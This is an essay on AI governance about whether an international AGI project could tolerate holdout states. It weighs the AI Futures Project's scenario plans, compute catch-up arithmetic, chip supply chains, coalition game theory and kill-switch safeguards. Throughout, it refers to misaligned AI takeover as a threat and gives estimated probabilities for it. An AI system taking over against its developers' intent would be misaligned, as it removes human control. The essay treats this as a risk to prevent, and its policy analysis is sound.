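If nobody can align a superintelligence with anything like present methods, a monopoly is valuable only if its owners are willing not to build superintelligence. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that they would be. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he predicts that people working on alignment with AI help would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks they would be more likely to push ahead than to back off, which would be the honest conclusion. If he is right, a monopoly might waste its greatest advantage. A project with a rival never has that advantage, because even if it refuses to build superintelligence, it cannot stop the holdout from building one.

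### Plan B

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, includes a story about a coalition of this kind. The scenario branches in 2029 into five possible American responses. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a slowdown in which the United States and China verify each other's compliance and open nearly all AI research to inspection. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's programme and uses the extra lead to work on safety. In Plan C, the leading company uses part of its existing lead to work on safety, and in Plan D everyone races at nearly full speed. Plan S is an indefinite halt to frontier development.

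In Hamamoto's account, Plan B begins when the president announces a US-led coalition. Countries that join and follow the rules will have access to frontier AI and share in its benefits. "Nations that don't will become our adversaries," the president adds. The government merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the main American laboratories into one project, which the president ultimately controls.

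Other countries then ask how they can check that the United States is keeping to its own rules. They get no satisfying answer, because Washington will not consider letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. Neither country is the villain of the story, but each fears that the other will get there first, and cyberattacks give way to physical sabotage. By 2031 advisers are pressing the president to choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war.

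The AI Futures Project thinks this plan, if done well, might achieve a longer slowdown than Plan C. But the group considers the risk of war high, and rates even a well-executed version as significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S. It also fears that a government would adopt the sabotage without the slowdown.

A scenario's plot can't confirm its assumptions, but this one does identify a practical weakness in a coalition's promises. Plan B's allies have no apparent share in control of the project, and giving them one would not address the outsiders' complaint that they cannot inspect anything. Forethought's split weights and kill switches would protect the founding members from the United States, but a government outside the project would hold neither a switch nor a piece of the weights. Any inspection rights for China would have to be an additional concession, and probably an unpopular one.

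The holdout could also sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its project. They compare it to nuclear deterrence. A coalition that appeared to be making such a bid might lose part of the lead it was formed to create because of sabotage.

### Lifland's estimates

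Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, compared the plans in a supplement called *Comparing Possible Plans*. His estimates, which Hamamoto reproduces, assume that the United States attempts each plan starting in early 2029. "Takeoff" is the time between AI that fully automates coding and AI that could take over. A "misaligned takeover" is a takeover by AI systems with goals their developers did not intend.

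| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China | About 2 years with cyberattacks, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C: leading company burns part of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
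| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

These figures are Lifland's own judgements. He says he is "very much not confident" in their exact values, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He did not score Plan S, so the table does not compare a halt with the other plans. He also scored a campaign of sabotage, which differs somewhat from a multinational project with a rival.

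With those reservations, the figures give some support to a second-best plan. Plan B raises the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover by 25 percentage points over Plan D, slightly more than half of what Plan A would add. But Plan C+ adds 20 points without sabotage and has the same chance of a great future as Plan B. On Lifland's numbers, most of the improvement comes from slowing down, and attacking China's programme adds very little.

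His colleagues disagree about how much a short slowdown is worth. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70%, and their co-author Ryan Greenblatt at about 20%. In an earlier set of plans with similar labels, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at only 7% for a Plan A with ten years of heavy investment in safety. His Plan B relied on the American government securing a lead of one to three years, and his Plan C on a company's lead of two to nine months. A coalition's value depends heavily on which of these leads it could obtain.

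### A longer lead, or a national race under another name?

The case for going ahead without the holdout is that the realistic alternative is worse. Suppose hurried national efforts would have a 0.4 chance of producing a safe system if one of them finished first, and everything else in the earlier example stays the same. The chance of a safe outcome without a project is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.37. The hurried project raises it to 0.44, a gain of 0.07, compared with the 0.43 that a monopoly would add.

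In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) defends a similar compromise for companies. If a global pause proves impossible, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. He wants them to start at the last moment, when they can study systems close to superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the world cannot get a pause in time. Governments could apply the same reasoning, and might find it easier than companies to enforce an agreement on each other.

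The plan works only if the leader uses its lead for safety, and the AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of a race to do so, or to have much of a lead. In its story of Plan C, the leading laboratory grudgingly pauses until its competitors begin to catch up. The companies then tell the president that they could devote 20% of their compute to safety and still move comfortably faster than China. The pause ends there, without anyone rejecting safety, because each party can find a reason to accept less of it.

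Critics can add that a coalition without China would be an American project with foreign investors. The United States would supply most of the compute and, under Forethought's plan, hold 52% of the votes. People's Daily's *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026), an opinion piece from the *Global Times*, makes a similar complaint. It responds to a Reuters report that the United States was preparing to make dozens of countries choose sides by excluding any country that joined Beijing's framework from the American-led AI alliance. The article calls this coercion and compares it to an iron curtain. Chinese state media would probably have objected to almost any American alliance, but a rule that excludes China's partners makes the objection easier to believe.

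A multinational project could improve on a national race if its members have the power to hold the leader to its commitments. In Plan B the allies receive benefits and the president decides, whereas in Forethought's draft the founders share the major decisions. If the founders agreed in advance to use a set part of the lead for safety, Washington would need the consent of others to break that agreement. This advantage is fragile, because the allies may be just as afraid of losing to China and may vote to hurry.

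The AI Futures Project's judgements are consistent with this. In his list of further research, Larsen includes a "CERN for AI" among the plans that might rival Plan A. He defines it as an international project to develop frontier AI, with regulation keeping all other projects substantially behind. This condition is less strict than a full monopoly, because it allows other projects to exist. The group considers a coalition in open conflict with China much worse than Plan A. Nobody has yet worked through a CERN for AI in the detail that *AI 2040* gives to its own proposal, so its place on the list is only a promising guess.

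## How many holdouts could a project tolerate, and which ones?

A project could probably tolerate dozens of holdouts that have no advanced chips, but it may not be able to tolerate even one that has a large share of the world's compute. A holdout's capability matters much more than the number of holdouts, as simple probability shows.

Suppose n states stay outside, and each has a chance p of building a dangerous system before the project has finished its safety work. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one state does so is

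1 − (1 − p)^n.

If twenty weak holdouts each have a 0.2% chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is 3.9%. One strong holdout with a 30% chance is nearly eight times as dangerous as all twenty. Matching it would take about 178 weak holdouts, almost as many as the United Nations' 193 members. If the strong holdout and the twenty weak ones all stay out, the chance of a dangerous system is 32.7%. Recruiting every weak one lowers this to 30%, while recruiting only the strong one lowers it to 3.9%.

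These values of p are invented, and p can change. All the holdouts can read the same published research, so a discovery that makes dangerous AI cheaper to build helps them all. If p rises from 0.2% to 2% for each of the twenty weak holdouts, their combined chance becomes 33%, which is higher than the strong holdout's. A project can therefore ignore many weak holdouts only while p stays low for each of them.

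Even harmless holdouts create problems. In response to the objection that its proposed halt would need every country to join, MIRI points out that members have to pay to monitor the states that stay out, and that this expense could deter smaller countries from joining. Members could also move forbidden research to a country where nobody is checking.

### How long does a shortage of compute hold a state back?

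Suppose that, with today's algorithms, it takes C operations to train a system at some fixed level of danger, and that the holdout can muster only a fraction f of that. If better algorithms cut the requirement g-fold every year, it falls to C/g^t after t years. The holdout reaches the danger level when C/g^t = fC, so

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g).

A reasonable central value for g is 6, the estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It then measures how much capability rises with compute in three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stays the same and the amount of compute varies. Using that relationship to convert each year's improvement in algorithms into compute gives a sixfold saving. The relationship differed widely between the three families,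 so the full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold.

| Holdout's share of the required compute | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| A thousandth | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the cut in a holdout's compute, so each tenfold cut adds the same amount, about 15 months at g = 6. Even depriving a rival of 90% of its chips, which would be an extraordinary diplomatic achievement, would delay it by only that long.

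The slower rate in the table is close to several estimates of three- to fourfold progress collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The faster rate is for followers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it averages the data. Its overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Followers may move faster because they know the result is possible, may learn how the leader got it, and can train on the output of the leader's models (distillation). Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main estimate, which may therefore be too low for a holdout with access to a better model.

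The evidence for the faster rate is shaky. A commenter on the post objected that its results varied absurdly between capability levels, from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold in one version, and that developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. Yet the commenter, taking the post's data at face value, predicted a saving of roughly 13-fold over the next year, not far from the post's own estimate.

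### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The most important exception is a holdout that does not share in the progress. The estimates of g come from an industry in which researchers publish, change jobs and study one another's products. If the project kept its methods secret and its members banned similar research at home, the holdout would have to make its own discoveries. If its algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, having a tenth of the required compute would delay it by 5.7 years, and having a thousandth would delay it by 17. MIRI's view that a state with little compute would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage makes sense under this assumption but looks optimistic at g = 6.

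But secrecy about algorithms may not be enough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. A project that sells access to its models gives buyers a source of such data. Forethought's plan would offer access to countries in good standing, and a holdout could try to buy access through one of them.

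A holdout's computing power also matters. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, some advances bring their full benefit only in very large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is worth a 10- to 50-fold increase in compute at large scale. A holdout with few chips may therefore gain little from reading about a discovery. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of progress could depend on scale, and say they lack the data to test this.

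The formula also counts only the final training run. A developer first needs to run many experiments, some of which fail. If the holdout has to repeat this work, its chips provide a smaller share of the compute it needs. Training for longer does not help much. With a tenth of the chips, a three-month run takes thirty months, and at g = 6 the holdout would finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms.

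The holdout's hardware may also grow in the meantime. If its compute grows h-fold each year, the denominator of the formula becomes ln(g) + ln(h). Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If g is 6, a holdout whose compute grew at that rate would make up a hundredfold shortage in 1.5 years instead of 2.6.

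If members refuse to supply the holdout with chips, its stock will shrink as old ones wear out. MIRI counts this in the coalition's favour, but a holdout that lost a fifth of its chips every year would still make up the hundredfold shortage in 2.9 years.

### A limit ten times above the frontier

The same arithmetic causes trouble for any compute limit that members set. Forethought's draft treaty sets one at 10^27 operations. A member may train a larger model only with the project's approval, and under oversight to check that the model is not becoming able to automate much of AI research. A non-member keeps its good standing, and therefore its share of the profits, if it verifiably stays under the same limit.

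Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of these models advanced the frontier, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports, and some took far fewer operations. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. A country could therefore use ten times as much compute as Anthropic used to train one of these models and still collect its dividend from the project. At g = 6, a tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to 1.3 years of algorithmic progress.

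"Most" allows for exceptions. A commenter replying to backslashN argues that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26, and suggests 3 × 10^26 for one of them, which is still less than a third of Forethought's limit. By the commenter's guesses, the first Claude model to exceed the limit would be one Anthropic has not yet trained. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a less skilled holdout might need more compute for the same result.

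Forethought would let the project change the limit as algorithms improve. To hold capability constant at g = 6, the project would have to cut the limit from 10^27 to about 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 2.8 × 10^25 after two. Anthropic earlier supported 10^26 as a starting point for regulating large developers' models, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25. If outsiders were limited to 10^25, they would stay about 1.3 years behind a model trained with 10^26. If they were limited to 10^24, which MAGIC's designers suggested in 2023, they would stay about 2.6 years behind.

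A lower limit is harder to enforce because a developer needs fewer chips to exceed it. Nvidia's H100, which researchers use as a standard unit of computing capacity, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, a three-month run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100s. A run of 10^25 needs 3,200, and a run of 10^24 needs 320, which would fit in forty servers. A very low limit would also restrict far more developers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations, so the MAGIC limit would have ruled it out.

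One alternative is to limit something closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw language model compresses text. A loss limit would not need lowering every time algorithms improved. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but warns of drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A loss limit also suits laboratories that are willing to publish their results much better than a hostile state, because members can look for a holdout's data centres but would have to rely on the holdout to report its loss truthfully.

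### Who has the compute?

The United States has obtained 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%, including chips it makes itself, according to customs records and production data that the research institute Epoch AI summarises in *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is still rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

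The largest sites are even more concentrated. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts more than 60 in operation or under construction in July 2026. China has three of the top 60. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

A holdout's share of the world's AI compute can make it look weaker than it is, because no developer uses all of its country's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory had perhaps 15% between them. A government whose companies held 10% could therefore force them to pool it and give one project about as much compute as a leading American laboratory has,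 though this would badly hurt everyone else in the country who uses AI.

The amount of compute required matters more than anyone's share of the total. The world has the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A run of 10^26 operations needs 32,000, less than 0.2% of that. Many countries could find enough chips for a model of the size Anthropic described, but they lack Anthropic's knowledge of how to use them. AGI may take much more compute than these models did, but nobody knows how much, so nobody can say exactly which countries are too weak to matter.

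A state can also acquire compute quickly. Finke uses building times to work out how much notice a state should give before it withdraws from a halt, and reports that the fastest plan for a gigawatt data centre allows 12 months. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months. A country that looks harmless could therefore have a serious data centre about four months later if somebody sold it the chips.

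### States that matter as suppliers

That last condition makes some states important for reasons unrelated to their own AI industries. According to MIRI, the chip supply chain depends on a handful of companies. Nvidia and other American firms design most of the chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the processors, in only a couple of plants. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor.

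In the short run, South Korea and Taiwan may be at least as hard to replace as the Netherlands, although the Dutch company ASML has the most complete monopoly. Memory and advanced packaging (joining processor and memory into a finished unit) limited AI chip output in 2025 more than the processors themselves did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. South Korea supplies memory, and Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips.

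If one of these countries stayed outside, it could ruin the project without ever training a dangerous model itself, by supplying a state that would. Forethought makes several of them founders because of this hard power. To get good terms from Washington, they could threaten to stop selling chips or chip-making machines to the United States, or to sell them to China instead. Forethought concedes that such demands look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave very differently once they believe AGI is close.

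Taiwan is the awkward case. Forethought leaves it off the list of founders to accommodate China, but if China then declined to join, the project would have excluded the world's most important chip-maker as a founder without gaining anything. It would make more sense to agree on Taiwan's obligations as a supplier before settling its membership status.

### A small state outside

A country with no AI chips can't train a frontier model by itself in a reasonable time. MIRI adds that even if the country obtained a copy of one, it could not run it cheaply enough to compete.

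Some medium-sized countries do have chips. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, for example, has 24,000 processors. If each is about as fast as an H100, the machine could perform nearly 8 × 10^25 operations in three months. Suppose reaching the danger level currently takes 10^28 operations. A holdout with a machine like Jupiter would then have f = 0.0076 and reach that level in 2.7 years at g = 6. With only 1,000 chips, it would need 4.5 years.

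A project that expected to finish its safety work within two years could ignore both countries, as long as neither obtained more chips, but one that expected to need five years could not safely ignore either. If alignment is hard, more holdouts become dangerous the longer the project takes.

Whether a project can tolerate a holdout depends on researchers as well as chips. Few researchers know how to advance frontier AI, and MIRI worries that even a small number of them could greatly strengthen an outside country's programme by moving there. A rich state with few scientists of its own might attract those who dislike the project's rules. Openly released models also help a newcomer, which can start with a trained model instead of building its own.

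The project's best protection against small states is that suppliers can refuse to sell them chips. Most small states would also gain little from racing, given the profits, access and promises of protection that countries in good standing would receive under Forethought's proposal. A small state that wanted to build AGI anyway would have to hide a large purchase of chips from the countries that make them.

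### China outside

China is a different sort of holdout because it already has enough compute for models like those Anthropic described. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. That puts the total at about two million, and a run of 10^26 operations would use 1.6% of it for three months.

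Compute still affects how far behind China is. The American share since 2022 is 7.2 times China's. If both countries' hardware grows at the world rate and g is 6, the formula gives a gap of about eight months, close to Finke's estimate of seven. The agreement may be partly luck, since the calculation ignores how each country divides its chips among developers, and China's hardware may be growing more slowly than the world's.

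By the same calculation, if China's computing power stopped growing but China could still follow American research, the lead would be about five months longer, at 13 months. If the project also kept its methods secret, and China improved its algorithms only threefold a year on its own, the lead would be nearly 22 months.

China's own chip industry is too small to close the gap in AI compute soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. A coalition that included Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have a real chance of widening the gap if it could enforce its rules against smugglers.

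On present evidence, a project without China has a lead of a little over half a year. That is enough time for six months of safety work but far too little for three years. The project could tolerate China's absence only if alignment turned out to be fairly easy, or if the members could extend the lead to several times its present length.

### Both leading powers outside

The project is hardest to defend if the United States stays out too. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argue that such a project would still be worthwhile. They call the potential members "bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI talent and resources but are too small to stay at the frontier alone.

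The G7 countries other than the United States start with little computing power. In October 2025 data on computing clusters, they had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, against 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which would considerably improve that position if it builds them on time. One such site could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Anthropic's disclosure therefore makes the memo's main technical claim, that a coalition of this kind could train frontier models, more believable than it was in 2025.

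The coalition would still have to pay to stay there. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. In a note, they cite another forecast that puts clusters at hundreds of billions of dollars by the same year. They accept that their members cannot match American spending in the short term, and recommend betting on new methods that need less scale. Their examples are DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which spent less and came fairly close to the frontier without overtaking it.

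The memo's case on talent is stronger. By its count, 87 of the hundred most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because it includes researchers who left for American laboratories years ago, and the plan depends on persuading many of them to return.

Hardware is the larger weakness. According to the memo's own notes, getting enough computing power means, in practice, buying American chips. In this case, the United States would be both a holdout and the project's main supplier, so Washington could slow the project down whenever it became a nuisance.

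If such a project slowed down or paused at a dangerous point, two stronger competitors would carry on. It could also make the race slightly more dangerous by adding a third team. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 75% with three, assuming maximum enmity and the widest spread of capabilities. A newcomer that was clearly behind would add less risk.

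The project could achieve more modest aims. Abecassis and colleagues expect members to gain productivity, military strength and protection against a foreign supplier that cuts off access or changes its terms. They also hope the project could sell reliable AI to industries that need to trust their tools, and compete for researchers by being more responsible than the companies. Even if it never reached the frontier, its members would have data centres, datasets and trained people. None of this requires a monopoly. The argument for the project is mainly about sovereignty and should be judged on that basis.

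A bridge-power project might also help bring about a safer arrangement. Forethought imagines a small group of democracies forming a coalition before negotiating with the United States, because together they would have more bargaining power. They could threaten to build their own "Airbus for AGI", or buy up chips and promise to use them only in an international project. A bridge-power project would make both threats more credible, and it might contribute most to safety by eventually merging into a larger project.

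### When is a holdout tolerable?

The first condition is that the holdout has too little compute. If the project is already at the danger level and needs T years for safety work, the catch-up formula gives the largest share of the required compute that a holdout can safely have:

f < g^(−T).

| Time needed for safety work | Largest tolerable share, g = 6 | Largest tolerable share, g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
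| 6 months | 41% | 82% |
| 1 year | 17% | 67% |
| 2 years | 2.8% | 44% |
| 5 years | 1 part in 7,800 | 13% |
| 10 years | 1 part in 60 million | 1.7% |

The last row should not be taken literally, because algorithms may well run out of improvements before they become 60 million times more efficient. But it shows that a project planning for a long pause cannot rely on controlling chips alone. If algorithms improve rapidly and the holdout has access to the improvements, almost any country with a data centre becomes a danger within ten years. The project can tolerate a fairly well-equipped holdout for several years if members can keep their methods secret and the holdout is slow to find its own.

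Early detection is the second condition, and it matters most for holdouts that have yet to build anything. Suppose a state can build a data centre in four months and train its model in three. Members have seven months to respond if they notice the construction at once, but only three if they notice when the machines start running. Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 of them, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and intelligence services can presumably find more. Smaller sites are harder to find, and every improvement in algorithms reduces the number of chips a holdout needs, so a project that easily detected dangerous training in its first year might struggle to in its fourth. Detection is also useless unless members can act on what they find.

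Finally, the project's lead has to last longer than the safety work, with some allowance for theft and for arguments among the members. A small state with few chips can meet all three conditions for several years. China already fails the first, and detection helps little against a programme it runs openly. With China outside, the members would have to make the system safe in roughly seven months or find a way to extend their lead.

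## Why would a major power refuse to join, and what terms might change its mind?

A major power might refuse to join because it wants to free-ride, enjoying the safety that other states' restraint produces while giving up nothing itself. Such a state hopes the project will succeed, because it expects to share in the results. A major power might also refuse because it fears a project that a rival controls. In that case it hopes the project will fail, and may try to undermine it.

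The main problem with environmental treaties is free-riding. If most of the world cuts its emissions, a country that refuses still gets the same milder climate, and the countries that signed gain no power over it. A successful AGI project, however, could gain a great deal of power over outsiders. As *The Manhattan Trap* points out, the usual case for racing to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. A nuclear power that believes this will see a rival's project as a threat to its survival, which is a much stronger reason to stay out than the cost of cutting emissions is to refuse an environmental treaty.

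### Why stable coalitions tend to be small

The standard theory of free-riding comes from work on cartels. *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) considers firms that keep prices high by limiting their output. A firm outside the cartel gets the high price without limiting its own output, so members are tempted to leave. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applies the same reasoning to treaties, which countries must have their own reasons to keep because no world government will enforce them.

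Let M(k) be what each member gets when a coalition has k members, and O(k) what each outsider gets. The coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving,

M(k) ≥ O(k − 1),

and no outsider gains by joining,

O(k) ≥ M(k + 1).

For example, take ten identical countries that each decide how much pollution to cut. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2 and is worth q to each of the ten, including itself. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because anything more would cost it more than it gets back. Members of a coalition also count the benefits to one another, so each of k members cuts k units. This gives

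M(k) = 10 − k + k²/2 and O(k) = 10 − k + k² − 1/2.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

If all ten countries cooperate, each gets a payoff of 50. But a country that leaves gets 81.5, because the other nine still cut nine units each. The largest stable coalition has three members. Each member gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving, while an outsider gets 15.5 and would get only 14 by joining. This coalition achieves about 12% of the gain from full cooperation. With a hundred countries, the largest stable coalition would still have three members, and it would achieve about 0.1% of the gain from full cooperation.

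Barrett found that a self-enforcing agreement can keep many signatories only when full cooperation is not much better than no cooperation, so stable coalitions tend to be small when cooperation matters most.

Paying outsiders to join is of limited help, because existing members may then leave. The three members could each give 0.5 to a fourth country, which would bring it up to the 15.5 it gets outside and leave them with 13.5 each instead of 11.5. But any one of them could then get 15.5 by leaving while the other three carried on, so the payment works only if the original members have already committed to staying. Penalties for leaving, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, avoid this problem.

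With AGI, the sacrifice asked of a state is to slow or stop its frontier training. Everyone is safer when fewer developers take risks, so a state that keeps training gets some of that safety as well as the commercial and military benefits of its own AI.

### What changes when one side can win

The pollution model leaves out power, and fear of a coalition's power can lead states to join it. Suppose each outsider also loses 3.5 for every member, because the members might use what they build against it. An outsider facing nine members would then get 81.5 − 31.5 = 50, exactly what it would get by joining, so a coalition of all ten becomes stable.

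This works only if membership protects countries from being dominated. If one country runs the project and can dominate the other members as easily as outsiders, the tenth country would still suffer the loss as a member, and joining would also make the project stronger. It would get 50 − 35 = 15 inside and 50 outside, so it stays out. A state's decision depends on how much protection membership gives it, and for a major power that depends on how much control it has over the project.

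The model also treats the ten countries as identical, but a major power may hope to win the prize itself. If so, other states' restraint both makes it safer and improves its chance of finishing first.

How far would such a state have to trust the project before it agreed to stop? Score a safe victory of its own as 1, and score both a disaster and life at a rival's mercy as 0, as a state with the greatest possible enmity would. Let a be its chance of winning with a safe system if it stays outside. Let p be the chance that the project's system is safe if the state stops, and m the value of the promised terms if the project keeps them. If the state thinks the project will keep its promises with probability q, stopping is at least as good as racing when

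p × q × m ≥ a, or q ≥ a/(p × m).

The next table is based on the invented safety figures from the earlier comparison of easy, moderate and hard alignment, and on the assumption that the promised terms are worth half as much as victory.

| What the state believes | Its chance of finishing first | Chance its system is safe | Trust it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard, race is even | 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% |
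| Alignment is moderate, race is even | 0.5 | 0.3 | 38% |
| Alignment is easy, race is even | 0.5 | 0.8 | 84% |
| Alignment is easy, state is ahead | 0.7 | 0.8 | No promise is enough |

The more dangerous a government thinks AI is, the less it needs to trust its rival before joining a shared project. But the officials who worry least about losing control of AI are probably also the keenest to race, so an offer that appeals to this worry will be least persuasive to the governments most likely to race.

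### The offer to countries in good standing

Forethought's Intelsat for AGI proposes terms for countries that do not join. To be in good standing, a country must verifiably stay under the project's limit on training runs and must not launch cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it gets part of the project's 10% equity reserve. It can also buy access to the models the project chooses to release and trade in products developed by AI, but only members can buy frontier chips. Members promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty and to give it a fair share of any resources that AI makes newly valuable.

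The equity gives a major power little reason to join. The project would divide half of the reserve equally among countries and the other half by population. If every country except the nine founders were in good standing, China would get about 0.03% of the project from the first half and a little under 1% from the second. That is a small share for a country with about a sixth of the world's people and the second-strongest AI industry to accept for leaving the race, though even 1% of the profits from AGI might be an enormous sum.

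A country of ten million people with no frontier developers would also get about 0.03%, in return for promising not to do something it could not do anyway. The offer therefore appeals most to countries whose restraint makes little difference.

China could get more by joining. Forethought would encourage it to, and if China bought all 23% of the equity on sale, it would hold more than the eight non-US founders combined. It would also get a board seat and the right to buy chips. But major decisions need the agreement of six of the nine founders as well as two thirds of the votes. China would not be a founder, so its equity would give it influence only over the vote. At the price the founders pay, 23% of a trillion-dollar training run would cost China $230 billion.

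### Could a rival believe the promises?

Whether a country is in good standing is a major decision, which the United States can block but cannot pass alone. Washington could therefore deny a country good standing by itself if the project had to vote to confirm it, but would need support from its allies if the project had to vote to remove it. Forethought's draft treaty does not specify which vote is required, and this may be the most important detail in the treaty for China.

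Enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision, so a vote to do it cannot pass without American support. A Chinese negotiator would probably notice that the United States could block enforcement if it broke the promise to respect other countries' sovereignty.

The project's method of counting votes could further weaken the limits on American power. Shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale and the project counted only countries' votes, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, just over the two thirds needed for a major decision. The only remaining check on it would then be that six founders must agree.

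The requirement not to attack members gives the project an easy excuse to withdraw its benefits. Major powers routinely break into one another's computer networks, so the United States could nearly always accuse China of aggression. Forethought mentions China and Russia as countries that might not be in good standing, and hopes chip suppliers would promise not to sell to them.

The timing is also bad for China. It would have to stop training now, but the promises matter most after the project has built AGI, when the project least needs China's cooperation. Members would replace the draft treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. China would negotiate the replacement without a frontier AI programme, facing a project that might already have superintelligence.

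### What switches and split weights add

If each founder can use a kill switch alone, the kill switches are a stronger check on the United States than the split model weights. Decrypting the weights takes six of the nine founders, so blocking the United States that way would require four founders to refuse.

If Washington tried to break its promises, and each of the other eight founders had an independent 30% chance of resisting, there would be a 19% chance that at least four would refuse to decrypt the weights and a 94% chance that at least one would use its switch. These figures are too optimistic, because allies that depend on the same protector would probably give in together. The switch would also have to work in data centres that are in the United States and guarded by Americans. Splitting the weights protects them best in storage, because once the founders have unlocked a model for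 use, whoever controls the building could try to copy it.

American allies hold all the switches, and they might well resist a threat to themselves but do nothing about one to China. If each had only a 5% chance of acting on China's behalf, the chance that at least one would use a switch would fall to 34%, and the split weights would almost never help. Even so, 34% is close to the 38% trust that a state needs in the table's second row. A good kill switch might therefore bring a government that already thinks AI is fairly dangerous close to accepting, even if it assumes that Washington will try to cheat.

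Giving China its own off switch would reassure it much more, but China could then shut down the project whenever it liked. The two sides could instead agree that China may use the switch only after a specified breach, but they would then need a judge both accepted to decide whether a breach had occurred.

A state that has stopped training can also protect itself by keeping its chips and researchers ready to resume. The project then has a continuing reason to keep its promises, because the state can start training again if the project breaks them. But if the state can restart quickly, its pause gives the project little protection.

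### "The Manhattan Trap"

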